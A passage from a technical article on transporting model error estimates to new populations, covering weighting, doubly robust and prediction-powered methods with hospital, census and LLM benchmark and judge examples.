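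estimated target error = average loss of the labelled cases + ω × (average predicted loss of all target cases − average predicted loss of the labelled cases)

The term in brackets corrects for a labelled sample that contains too many easy or hard cases. Suppose the random sample contains 90 younger and 110 older patients instead of 80 and 120. If their average losses are 7 and 28, the labelled average is 18.55, which is slightly too low. A loss model fitted on the developers' data predicts losses of 4 and 16, which average 11.2 over all 1,000 patients and 10.6 over the labelled ones. The analyst estimates ω as the slope of the actual losses on the predicted ones in the labelled cases, which is (28 − 7) / (16 − 4) = 1.75. The corrected estimate is 18.55 + 1.75 × 0.6 = 19.6.

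The loss model was badly wrong about the second hospital, but the answer is still right. On average, errors in the predictions shift both averages in the brackets by the same amount, so they cancel. The formula resembles the doubly robust estimator, but its observed losses come from the target, so we don't have to assume anything about the source.

The gain in precision depends on how well the predictions track the actual losses. In this example, age accounts for only about 10% of the variation in squared errors, so the standard error falls only from 2.3 to 2.2.

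Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, prove that with the best ω the variance in large samples is never larger than with the labelled cases alone. They also point out that the method adds nothing to an MSE estimate if the model's own prediction stands in for the missing outcome, because the predicted loss is then (g(X) − g(X))² = 0 for every case. The analyst needs a second model to predict the outcome or the loss. The model's own predictions can help in estimating the AUC and the rates at which a classifier flags true and false cases.

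### When the labelled cases have a different mix

Zou and colleagues extend the method to labelled cases that aren't a random sample. To estimate performance among the unlabelled cases, they weight each labelled case by its inverse odds of having a label, and apply the same weights to the predictions for the labelled cases in the correction term. They also cover performance in the whole population and among the labelled cases alone.

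The extension assumes conditional independence, and whether that is safe depends on how the labelled cases were chosen. If a social media company picks accounts for hand-labelling by their number of followers, selection depends only on a recorded covariate, so the assumption holds by design. The assumption is as uncertain as before if the labelled cases are another hospital's patients. With the developers' 1,000 patients as the only labelled cases, the method would return 11.2 again.

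Zou and colleagues simulated 2,500 datasets of 50,000 cases, in which a case's chance of being labeled ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 depending on its covariates. They estimated how well one marker identified a yes/no outcome. Predictions from a random forest that used all the covariates reduced the standard errors almost as much as the true probabilities did. Useless predictions left the standard error of the AUC unchanged. The coverage of the confidence intervals was close to the stated level throughout.

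They also used real data on 1,599 red and 4,898 white Portuguese wines to test how well a wine's density identifies the reds. They fitted a model of wine colour on 2,000 wines. For the rest, they kept each wine's colour label with probability 0.2 if its quality score was 6 or less and 0.3 if it was higher.

| | Labelled wines only | With predictions | All labels known |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.790 | 0.772 | 0.775 |
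| Standard error | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Share of reds flagged | 0.214 | 0.204 | 0.202 |
| Standard error | 0.026 | 0.012 | 0.012 |

Using the predictions roughly halved the standard errors, a reduction that would otherwise take about four times as many labels. Few applications will see as large a reduction, because the model that predicted the colour was almost perfect, with an AUC of 0.996. The researchers chose the labelling probabilities, so the test could not show what happens when selection depends on the outcome.

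## Does the correction work on real differences between populations?

In most of the tests so far, researchers wrote the rule that assigned cases to the source or the target, so they knew that the outcome depended on the covariates in the same way in both. The lung cancer study compared two real populations, but its survey had no diagnoses to check the estimate against. A better test would use populations that differ for reasons no researcher controlled, preferably with outcomes recorded in both.

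### When clinicians decide who has an outcome

Ulichney and Coston studied intensive-care patients at several American hospitals. Their outcomes were laboratory results, which exist only if a clinician ordered the test. Even the source outcomes therefore come from a selected group of patients, which is called the *selective labels* problem.

Suppose a model predicts the probability that a patient has raised troponin, a marker of damage to the heart muscle. The loss is the absolute difference between that probability and the test result (0 or 1), and it averages 0.1 for younger patients and 0.3 for older ones. The developers' hospital again has 800 younger and 200 older patients, but its clinicians tested only 200 of the younger ones and 100 of the older ones. Each tested younger patient therefore represents four younger source patients, and each tested older patient represents two. The estimate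 should weight each tested patient by this testing weight (4 or 2) multiplied by the inverse-odds weight.

| Age group | Source patients | Tested | Target patients | Inverse-odds weight | Testing weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 800 | 200 | 400 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Older | 200 | 100 | 600 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

The estimate is (200 × 2 × 0.1 + 100 × 6 × 0.3) / 1,000 = 0.22, which is correct if the losses depend only on age. Using only the testing weights gives 0.14, the model's error at the developers' own hospital. Using only the inverse-odds weights, divided by their sum, gives 0.25, because clinicians tested older patients more often, so those patients count too much.

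In general, if D is 1 for tested patients and 0 for the others,

target error = E[ ( f(X | S = 0) / f(X | S = 1) ) × ( D / Pr[D = 1 | X, S = 1] ) × L | S = 1 ]

The formula needs two conditions besides the usual ones. Source patients whom clinicians tested must have the same distribution of outcomes as untested source patients with the same covariates, and every kind of source patient must have some chance of being tested.

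The analyst can instead drop the untested patients and fit the membership model to the tested patients and the target patients. The inverse odds are then 400 / 200 = 2 and 600 / 100 = 6, the same as the products in the table. The doubly robust estimator that Ulichney and Coston propose is algebraically the one from Morrison and colleagues, with the tested patients as the source sample. Modelling the two steps separately may still be easier, because a clinician can judge a model of who gets tested. It is a mistake to fit the membership model to every source patient and then use its weights alone on the tested ones.

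### Real patients with simulated outcomes

The patients came from eICU, a database of more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions. Ulichney and Coston used hospital 208, whose patients are close to the database average in age and ethnicity, as the source. They chose three targets that differ from it. Hospital 443 has younger patients and more African Americans, hospital 199 has more white patients, and hospital 283 has older patients and more whose ethnicity is unknown or "other".

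In their main experiment, the researchers used real covariates but simulated the outcomes, using a formula in which risk rises with age, and which source patients had a test result. This let them calculate each model's true error in each target. They trained a random forest on 1,095 patients from hospital 208 and used another 730 for evaluation. About 30% of source patients had results, so the estimates relied on roughly 220 outcomes.

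The estimator with both corrections had the least bias at all three target hospitals. The estimator that corrected only for testing was about right when the target was hospital 208 itself, but biased elsewhere. The estimator that corrected only for covariates overestimated the error at every target, and the overestimate grew as testing depended more on age. Plain weighting with both weights was also clearly biased.

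The differences in total error, which includes random variation, were smaller. At hospital 443 the covariate-only estimator did about as well as the full one, as did the testing-only estimator at hospital 199. At hospital 283 the uncertainty was too large to tell which estimator was best.

The covariate-only estimator was at a disadvantage because, as the paper defines it, it fits the membership model to all source patients but sums the correction over only the tested ones, which is the mistake described above. When 30% of source patients have results, its correction for the loss model's errors is only about 30% of the right size, even if clinicians choose whom to test at random. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an analyst must account for testing, but weaker evidence that doing so requires a new estimator.

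The simulated selection was also mild. Even at the strongest setting, the formula in the appendix gives patients aged 80 to 89 about a 25% chance of a test, compared with about 31% for patients under 80. One formula also produced the outcomes at every hospital, so conditional independence was guaranteed. The experiment shows that the method can handle real differences in age, ethnicity, weight and type of unit, but it doesn't test whether real outcomes would satisfy the method's assumptions.

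### Real test results

In another experiment, Ulichney and Coston used real laboratory results from the first 12 or 24 hours of intensive care to define four outcomes: raised BNP (a sign of stress on the heart), raised troponin, raised creatine kinase (a sign of muscle damage) and low blood oxygen. A logistic regression trained at hospital 208 predicted each outcome from demographics, admission details and type of unit.

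The estimated error varied substantially between hospitals for BNP and low oxygen but was fairly stable for troponin and creatine kinase. The unadjusted source error was well below the full estimate for BNP at hospitals 443 and 199, and for low oxygen at hospital 199. If the full estimate is right, correcting for testing alone still left the error too low in these three cases. Adding the testing correction to the covariate correction changed the result in other cases, such as low oxygen at hospitals 443 and 283.

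These comparisons show only that the choice of correction matters, because nobody knows the true errors. The full estimate may also be wrong. Clinicians order a troponin test when they suspect a heart problem, often because of symptoms that the covariates don't include. Weights based on the covariates can't correct for this, as in the earlier example where researchers traced only half of the patients who died. The paper acknowledges that testing may depend on unrecorded severity.

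The target hospitals also tested some of their own patients, which allows a partial check. An analyst could measure the model's error on those patients, weighted to represent everyone at their hospital, and compare it with the transported estimate. This check would still assume that testing depends only on the covariates, but not that the hospitals have the same outcomes.

### Breaking one condition at a time

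Ulichney and Coston also ran fully simulated experiments in which they violated one condition and kept the others. When an unrecorded variable affected both who was tested and the outcome, all four estimators became more biased as its influence grew. The two that used both weights did best under mild and moderate violations, but none was reliable under large ones. The same happened when the distribution of the outcome given the covariates differed in the target population.

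The estimator performed better when the problem was poor overlap between source and target. When the researchers removed all test results from one end of the source's covariate range, it remained unbiased, probably because few target cases were at that end. As they moved more of the target into a region with few source cases, it had the smallest bias and total error of the four methods, though all four performed poorly.

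### How often does the outcome relation change?

Researchers can study whether conditional independence usually holds by using datasets that have outcomes from both populations. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky provide a method in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* that splits a change in a model's error into a part caused by differences in the covariates and a part caused by differences in the outcome given the covariates.

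They make the comparison on a *shared distribution*, which gives more weight to kinds of case that are common in both populations. If a kind of case makes up a share p of the source and q of the target, its share in the shared distribution is proportional to pq / (p + q). In the hospital example, this gives 64% younger and 36% older patients. If, as in the first section, the older patients' MSE is 16 in the source and 20 in the target, the overall MSE rises from 6.4 to 13.6.

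| Step | MSE | Change | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source patients, source errors | 6.40 | | |
| Shared mix, source errors | 8.32 | +1.92 | Covariates |
| Shared mix, target errors | 9.76 | +1.44 | Outcome relation |
| Target patients, target errors | 13.60 | +3.84 | Covariates |

The method attributes 1.44 of the 7.2 difference in error, or 20%, to the change in the outcome relation. Reweighting the source errors would give an estimate of 11.2, which misses 2.4 of the difference, or 33%. The two shares differ because the change in outcomes affects older patients, who are more common in the target than in the shared mix. The method's share is therefore only a rough guide to how much a weighted estimate would miss.

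The researchers tested the split on census data. A model trained to predict employment in West Virginia was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. They had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and is higher in Maryland, and the method attributed much of the drop to a change in how the predictors relate to employment. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginians, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

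Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), applied the split much more widely. They used census and traffic data to form pairs of a source and a target, mostly different states or cities, and kept the 169 pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87% of these pairs, the outcome relation accounted for more than half of the fall. (The paper's introduction gives 80%.) Their seven main examples vary a lot:

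| Source and target | Prediction | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to outcome relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York to Bogotá | Taxi trips | 16.1 | 100% |
| California to Puerto Rico | Income above $50,000 | 10.3 | 89% |
| Mississippi to Hawaii | Moving house | 8.3 | 82% |
| Nebraska to Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% |
| California to Oregon | Traffic accidents | 21.6 | 60% |
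| 2010 to 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% |
| Younger to older Californians | Income above $50,000 | 11.2 | 0% |

The researchers created the last example by resampling Californians so that most of the source was aged 25 or under and most of the target was older. Among the natural examples, only the comparison of two years mainly involved a change in covariates. The researchers suggest that missing covariates explain this pattern. For instance, the income model doesn't include the state of the local economy, and its largest discrepancies between California and Puerto Rico were among college graduates in business and education jobs.

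The 87% does not estimate how often weighting fails, because the pairs were selected for a sharp fall in accuracy, which a change in outcomes can cause. When the same researchers trained a model on the largest demographic group and tested it on the smallest, it did nearly as well as the best model for the smallest group. This suggests that the relation between covariates and outcomes was similar in both groups, although two groups can share a best classifier and still differ in risk.

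Later work agrees, but it isn't independent. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last updated August 2025), a revision of the study, covers 172 pairs from eight datasets and still finds that changes in how the outcome depends on the covariates are the most common. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same conclusion from 7,650 pairs, all from three of the same census datasets. It contrasts this with image data, where covariate changes dominate because a picture usually contains everything needed to label it.

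### Evidence from repeated experiments

In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) studied treatment effects rather than a model's error, but the assumption was the same. They used two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same social-science experiments, with 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. They treated one site as the source and another as the target. Using only covariates from the target, such as age, gender, education, income and political views, they calculated an interval that should usually contain the effect measured at the target.

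The intervals contained the measured effect too rarely, whether the researchers ignored the differences between sites or reweighted for the covariates. This happened even though the laboratories were following the same instructions. The paper also cites a study of welfare-to-work experiments in which differences in covariates explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

Jin and colleagues then asked whether the difference in covariates could predict the size of the difference that remains after reweighting. On a standardised scale, the shift in the outcome given the covariates was often smaller than the shift in the covariates. They therefore widened their intervals to allow for an outcome shift as large as the covariate shift. These intervals contained the measured effect as often as intended and were much narrower than worst-case intervals.

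The equivalent for a transported model error would be to use the difference between the two samples' covariates to choose the range of a sensitivity analysis, which the study does not test. Jin and colleagues also limit their conclusion to settings like replication projects, where sites differ for many small, accidental reasons. They say it may fail when, for example, one study recruits students and another recruits middle-aged people. A hospital that opens a maternity ward or moves to a retirement town is more like that case.

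This result may be compatible with the census studies, in which changes in the outcome relation caused most of the lost accuracy. Liu and colleagues measured lost accuracy in pairs chosen because the loss was large, while Jin and colleagues measured standardised distances between sites that were meant to be alike. A small shift in outcomes can greatly reduce a model's accuracy if it happens where the model is confident.

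### Other ways to estimate error without outcomes

An analyst who assumes covariate shift can still choose between several estimators, many of which use the model's confidence. If a model makes 100 predictions with 0.8 confidence and its confidence is accurate on average, it should get about 80 of them right. The analyst can therefore estimate accuracy by averaging the model's confidence over the target population.

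A model that is well calibrated in the source may not be in the target, even when conditional independence holds. Suppose that among cases with a predicted probability of 0.8, the true probability is 0.9 for younger people and 0.6 for older ones. If two thirds of these cases are younger in the source, the average is 0.8 and the model looks well calibrated. If two thirds are older in the target, the average is 0.7. The predicted probabilities have to be recalibrated for the target's mix of cases, which again means comparing the covariates.

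*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) proposes PAPE, a confidence-based method for yes/no outcomes that adapts to the shift without the user having to describe it. In a talk on the work, Kivimäki (2025) reports that PAPE's estimates of accuracy, F1 and the AUC were the closest to the true values among all the methods tested, across more than 900 combinations of a dataset and a model from US census data. Kivimäki also says that PAPE has no guarantee when the outcome given the covariates changes, or when the target contains cases that the source doesn't cover. Weighting has the same limitations, so PAPE may estimate more accurately under covariate shift but doesn't protect against either problem.

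The ranking also depends on the data. In *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) found that simply averaging the model's confidence beat more complex methods in many of their simulated covariate shifts, but the best method varied widely from case to case. In *Entropic Projection Alignment*, Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026) instead choose weights that match selected averages in the target while staying as close as possible to equal, much like the calibration weighting described earlier. They report that this method consistently beat the leading alternatives.

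### Broken data in a changing population

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, October 2026) tests weighting under harder conditions, where the records become faulty at the same time as the population changes. In the paper's music-service example, described earlier, weighting was also inaccurate when a real fall in activity coincided with a data fault. Its estimate of F1 was off by 0.11, compared with 0.06 for assuming no change.

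The paper's main experiments use twelve benchmark datasets and three datasets collected over time, which cover cancelled subscriptions, taxi trips and loan defaults. The differences between the earlier and later populations are real, but the researchers added the faults, such as missing fields, outdated values and changed codes. They compared weighting with assuming no change and with *optimal transport*, which matches each target case to a similar source case and uses that case's outcome. Their own method first reproduces the known fault in the source data, then reweights on the covariates that the fault didn't affect. The table gives the average error of the estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when some fields were missing.

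| Data | No change | Weighting | Optimal transport | Fault reproduced, then weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve benchmark datasets | 3.38 | 2.55 | 5.79 | 1.70 |
| Cancelled subscriptions | 13.45 | 4.87 | 6.27 | 2.95 |
| Loan defaults | 6.71 | 1.80 | 1.61 | 1.46 |

Across all the faults, datasets and measures, weighting beat assuming no change in 26 of 30 comparisons, tied in one and lost in three, all for F1. The combined method beat plain weighting in 29 of the 30, but it had the advantage of using information about which faults the researchers had added.

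Weighting hardly helped on the taxi-trip data, the only data with a numerical outcome. When codes and units changed, the weighted estimate of the root mean squared error was off by 0.153 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.155 for no correction and 0.019 for the combined method. Leaving the faulty fields out of the weights, without reproducing the fault, reduced the error in the F1 estimate from 17.0 to 9.0 points for subscriptions with outdated activity records, but raised the error in the accuracy estimate from 1.8 to 3.0 points for loans with missing fields.

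In the eighth week of the subscription data, the model's performance fell sharply as the cancellation rate nearly doubled from the week before. The combined method missed this drop, which was unrelated to the added faults. The researchers don't know the cause, but a change in how likely similar customers were to cancel would produce this pattern, and weights can't detect such a change.

### The same results, for and against

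The usual alternative to weighting is to quote the source error, and weighting beat this in most of the comparisons by Leest and colleagues, even with damaged data. The census results can also support weighting. In the traffic example, the model lost 21.6 points of accuracy between California and Oregon, and covariates accounted for 40% of that loss. A weighted estimate might therefore have shown a fall of roughly 9 points, enough to stop many people from using the model without checking it first.

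A critic can use the same example to argue that the user would still have expected about 13 points more accuracy than the model delivered. Between California and Puerto Rico, weighting might have revealed only about 1 of the 10 points lost. People also tend to trust a corrected estimate more than a source error, which they know was measured in a different population.

A correct adjustment for covariates can make the estimate worse. Suppose older patients' MSE at the second hospital is 8 instead of 16, perhaps because the hospital discharges them on a fixed schedule. The true target MSE is then 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.4, exactly the published source error, while the weighted estimate is 11.2. The older mix of patients raises the error and the change in outcomes lowers it by the same amount, but weighting accounts only for the mix. The studies of large falls in accuracy would rarely include such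 a case, because the model's overall performance hardly changes.

The West Virginia example suggests that the correction can succeed when an analyst can add the missing variable to the membership model, and that it fails when that variable separates the two populations completely. Weights based on the original covariates would have missed much of the fall in Maryland, but the census records education in both states, so an analyst could have added it to the model, like living arrangements in the hospital example. For Puerto Rico, the missing information is about the local economy, which separates the two populations completely, as the care-home shortage did, so reweighting Californians can't account for it.

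## Can the method predict a language model's error in use?

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, answers requests written in ordinary language. Its developers usually test it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a way to grade each answer, and report the average grade. Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* that benchmark prompts are generally not a random sample of real requests, and that the mix of requests that matters depends on how people use the model.

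Predicting a language model's error in use is the same problem as the one with the two hospitals. The benchmark prompts are the source sample, the users' prompts are the target sample, and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A company that runs a chatbot has plenty of users' prompts, but nobody has graded the answers.

Suppose half of a benchmark's prompts ask for code and half ask for writing. The model gets 90% of the coding prompts right and 60% of the writing prompts, so its published score is 75%. If only 20% of users' requests are about coding, the weights are 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 for coding and 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 for writing, and the estimated score in use is

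0.5 × 0.4 × 90 + 0.5 × 1.6 × 60 = 66%

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) calls this *exposure reweighting* and suggests taking the shares from usage logs. The reweighting requires a score for each topic, so it can't be done if the developer publishes only the 75%. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, therefore asks developers to keep the results for individual prompts. Reynolds cites a test in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Scores on individual questions moved by about 7 points, but gains and losses cancelled, so the average typically moved by only 0.7.

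*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) derives a more precise version for benchmarks on which only some answers have reliable grades. It weights by topic or difficulty and, like prediction-powered inference, uses automatic grades on all the answers to reduce random error. The paper's experiments on eight benchmarks estimate a model's score at each topic or level of difficulty, but don't test the version weighted to match the model's use.

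### The whole prompt as the covariate

We can never be sure that a list of patient covariates is complete, but for a language model we can let X be everything the model receives, including earlier messages and any hidden instructions from the operator. The model's answer then depends only on X and on random choices made while generating it, and the grade depends only on the prompt and the answer. A given prompt therefore has the same chance of a right answer whether it came from a benchmark or a user, so conditional independence holds by construction. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) build their method on this fact in *Importance Sampling is All You Need*. If the model and the grading stay fixed, only the distribution of prompts can change the average score.

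Search results and grading are hard to keep fixed between testing and use. A model that searches the web will find different pages next month, and those pages are not in the prompt. A benchmark's unit tests may pass code that a user would reject.

Many developers use a second language model, called a *judge*, to grade answers. According to *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), a judge's errors can change when a different model writes the answers, even if the prompts stay the same, because the judge may give higher scores to a certain style or length. An analyst who checks a judge on one model's answers therefore can't assume that it is equally accurate on another's.

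The larger difficulty is positivity. Users' prompts rarely match benchmark prompts word for word, so if X is the whole prompt, almost no target case has a matching source case. An analyst has to treat different prompts as alike, either by sorting them into topics or by using an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts.

Even then, the overlap may be small. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests used in safety tests, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a word-based measure, the average similarity was 0.18 among the benchmark prompts but 0.057 between them and the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, and attackers may write prompts much closer to the benchmarks.

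Users also differ from one another. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. They measured the similarity between sets of English prompts with MAUVE, a score near 1 for similar sets of texts and near 0 for very different ones. They fine-tuned three small models on one set of prompts, tested them on another, and had GPT-4o compare their answers with those of a model tuned on matching prompts.

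| Prompts that differ by | MAUVE | Model tuned on other prompts loses | It wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random samples) | 0.96 | | |
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 88% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

If prompts from two places differ as much as 0.05 suggests, a few prompts would carry most of the weight when prompts from one place are used to estimate error in the other. However, the size of the shift did not reliably predict its effect. Types of user differed less than time periods did, but losses were twice as frequent across types of user. The models compared across time also shared some of their training months, which would reduce the losses. All of these results concern where a model's training data came from. Seegmiller and Preum did not measure how one fixed model's error changed from one group to another, and they did not try reweighting.

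### What a topic leaves out

Sorting prompts by topic restores the overlap but can break conditional independence. If users' writing requests are harder than the benchmark's and the model gets only 50% of them right, its true score in use is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 50 = 58%, rather than the estimated 66%.

The difference could come entirely from the mix of prompts within the topic. Suppose the model gets 70% of easy writing prompts right and 30% of hard ones. If a quarter of the benchmark's writing prompts are hard and half of the users' are, the model gets 60% of writing prompts right on the benchmark and 50% in use. If the analyst could label each prompt as easy or hard, the weights would be 1.07 for easy prompts and 3.2 for hard ones, instead of 1.6 for both, and the estimate would be the correct 58%.

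*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* provides a way to limit this kind of error. If a covariate is missing from the weights, then

true score − estimated score = r × A × B

A is the typical amount by which the covariate would change the expected score of a benchmark prompt, B is the typical amount by which it would change the prompt's weight, and r is the correlation between the two changes. "Typical" means the square root of the average square. In the example, the expected score changes by +10 for easy writing prompts and −30 for hard ones, and the weight by −0.53 and +1.6. Easy writing prompts make up 37.5% of the benchmark and hard ones 12.5%, so

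A = √(0.375 × 10² + 0.125 × 30²) = 12.2 points

B = √(0.375 × 0.53² + 0.125 × 1.6²) = 0.65

One hidden feature drives both changes in opposite directions, so r is −1 and the true score is 58%, 8 points below the estimate of 66%. An analyst who doesn't know the feature has to guess r, A and B. To guide the guess, the paper suggests hiding a covariate that the analyst does have and measuring how much the estimate changes.

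The researchers tested the idea on GPT-4.1. The source was MATH, a benchmark of problems from school mathematics competitions, and the target was MATH-Perturb, which contains altered versions of those problems. The simple version changes surface details such as the numbers, and the hard version changes the reasoning needed. GPT-4.1 had probably seen the original problems during training. An altered problem can have almost the same embedding as the original, but the model can't answer it from memory.

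The doubly robust estimate was too optimistic for both versions, and more so for the hard one. Most of the models used to compute the weights hardly distinguished the hard problems from the originals, so their weights were all close to 1 and corrected almost nothing. The researchers then increased the assumed strength of the omitted variables until the worst case matched GPT-4.1's true performance, but they needed the grades on the target problems to find that strength. The altered problems also came from researchers rather than users.

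### Predicting one code benchmark from another

Shi, Jiang and colleagues tried to predict a model's score on a new code benchmark without running its tests. They turned each prompt into an embedding with BERT, an older language model, and trained two neural networks to estimate how common each embedding was, one in the source and one in the target. Dividing the target estimate by the source estimate approximates the ideal weight without a membership classifier. They capped the weights at their 90th percentile, then divided each by their sum.

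The researchers took two collections of programming tasks, one with 1,140 prompts and one with 992, and used each to predict the scores of four CodeLlama models on the other. The score was CodeBLEU, which measures how closely the generated code resembles a reference solution. The predictions were off by 1.1 points on average and 1.9 at most. The researchers measured the share of programs that passed their tests for only the smallest model, and those predictions were off by about 2 points.

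These numbers look excellent, but Shi, Jiang and colleagues don't report how well an unweighted average would have done. One of their comparison methods, a linear regression, missed by −0.5, −2.2, −3.4 and +0.9 points for the four models in one direction, and by the same amounts with the opposite sign in the other. An unweighted source average would produce this pattern, because its error is the source score minus the target score. If the regression was in effect an unweighted average, the two collections' scores differed by only about 1.7 points on average, and there was little shift to correct.

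The researchers also compared five caps on these same benchmarks and kept the best. With the other four, the average error was 2.2 to 2.8 points, worse than the regression's. With only 100 prompts on each side, the errors ranged from 6 to 17 points. Both collections contain similar programming tasks, and neither contains prompts from real users, so the study doesn't test the prediction a company would need.

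### Which quantity needs what

Estimating a model's average score on right-or-wrong grades requires only that prompts with the same covariates have the same chance of a right answer in both populations. Estimating its average human rating requires only that such prompts have the same average rating in both. Estimating a judge's error requires a stronger assumption, because that error depends on how much people disagree.

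Suppose people rate answers from 1 to 5, and a judge gives a certain answer a 4. In the source, half the raters give it 3 and half give it 4. In the target, half give it 2 and half give it 5. The average rating is 3.5 in both, but the judge's MSE against a single rating is

source: (1² + 0²) / 2 = 0.5

target: (2² + 1²) / 2 = 2.5

The judge's distance from the average contributes 0.25 to the error in both the source and the target. The rest of the error is the variance of the ratings, which is 0.25 in the source and 2.25 in the target. This is the variance problem from the hospital example, with raters in place of patients. Weighting the prompts can't correct it, even if the prompts and answers are identical in the source and the target.

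If X includes the prompt and the answer, the requirements are as follows.

| Quantity in use | What must be the same given X |
|---|---|
| Share of right answers | Chance of a right answer |
| Average human rating | Average rating |
| Difference between two judges' MSEs | Average rating |
| One judge's MSE against ratings from 1 to 5 | Average and variance of the ratings |
| A judge's Brier score against yes/no ratings | Share of raters who say yes |
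| A judge's mean absolute error | In general, the whole distribution of ratings |

Averaging several raters before scoring the judge reduces the variance but can make the judge seem far better than a human, largely because the judge is compared with a less noisy standard. With three raters per answer in the target, the judge's MSE against their average is 0.25 + 2.25 / 3 = 1.0, while one rater's mean squared difference from another is 2 × 2.25 = 4.5. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports this effect on real data. Scoring against pooled labels often made judges appear to match or beat people, but with a matched human baseline, people did better overall on all three benchmarks.

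### When the raters differ too

One remedy is to include the raters' characteristics in the covariates. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, define X as characteristics such as the rater's age and education, together with an embedding of the prompt and answer. Some raters skip items or fail attention checks, so each rating also needs a weight for the chance that the rater completed it. Intensive-care patients needed the same two corrections when clinicians decided whom to test. The method also has a language model rate each answer as a person with given characteristics would, and uses these "persona" ratings to help predict the human ones.

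Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on two sets of conversations, PRISM and DICES. In PRISM, the source conversations were about controversial topics and the target conversations were unguided. In DICES, the source conversations contained one type of harm and the target conversations contained several. They also varied the mix of raters and how many raters dropped out.

| Method | PRISM: average error (scale 1–100) | PRISM: coverage of 95% intervals | DICES: average error (scale 1–4) | DICES: coverage |
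|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain source average | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Weighting alone | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| Best existing prediction-powered method | 0.63 | 66% | 0.04 | 40% |
| Doubly robust | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

Weighting alone did worse than no correction, probably in part because the paper's weighted estimate divides by the number of source ratings instead of the sum of the weights. The doubly robust version did best when it estimated a combined weight for the shift and the dropout in one step. When it estimated the two separately and divided one by the other, its coverage on DICES fell to 32%.

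Neither the PRISM test nor the DICES test involves the users of a deployed system. The "human" ratings in PRISM came from GPT-5. People supplied the ratings in DICES, but the researchers created the differences between source and target. The method also assumes that similar raters judge similar content alike in both populations. Guerdan and colleagues show that it can estimate both the average and the variance of ratings, but their experiments cover only averages. Because the variance estimate comes from the source ratings, it would miss any extra disagreement in the target population that the recorded characteristics don't explain.

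### Moving a judge to a new subject

Developers often use a sample of hand-graded answers to correct a judge's average grade. Subtracting the judge's average error on that sample works only if the average error is the same in use. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If half the answers in the hand-graded sample are right, the judge accepts 57.5% and overstates the score by 7.5 points. If 80% are right in use, the judge accepts 80% and its errors cancel, but the correction lowers the estimate to 72.5%.

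*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) warns about such corrections and instead assumes label shift, meaning that the judge is as likely to accept a right answer in one place as in the other, and likewise for a wrong answer. This gives (0.80 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 80%, the correct share, but it would fail if the wrong answers in use were harder for the judge to spot.

In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) examined judges that state a probability that an answer is right. These judges are often overconfident, so developers adjust the probabilities with a curve fitted on graded answers. Afrin and Shihab fitted curves in one subject and applied them in another, using 13 judges and eight subjects, including mathematics, summarising and code. With two sets of answers, this gave 1,176 transfers.

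They first checked the weighting on artificial shifts with known answers. In one shift designed to need weights, the average Brier score in the target was 0.324 without weights and 0.256 with them, about the same as with the true weights (0.257). On the real differences between subjects, it was 0.362 with or without weights.

The weights made no difference because a classifier could tell the two subjects' questions apart perfectly. All the source questions looked about equally different from the target questions, so their weights were nearly equal. The effective sample size of 23.9 out of 24 was misleading, just as it was for the developers who had no older patients.

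Grading 16 answers from the new subject helped much more. A curve fitted to those 16 answers gave a worse Brier score than the raw probabilities in 9% of transfers, compared with 34% for the usual curve fitted in the old subject. Each subject had only 40 questions, and the answers came from two very small models, so the results of individual transfers were noisy. The subjects were also standard benchmarks, which differ from one another more than one month's users differ from the next month's.

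### Replaying real conversations

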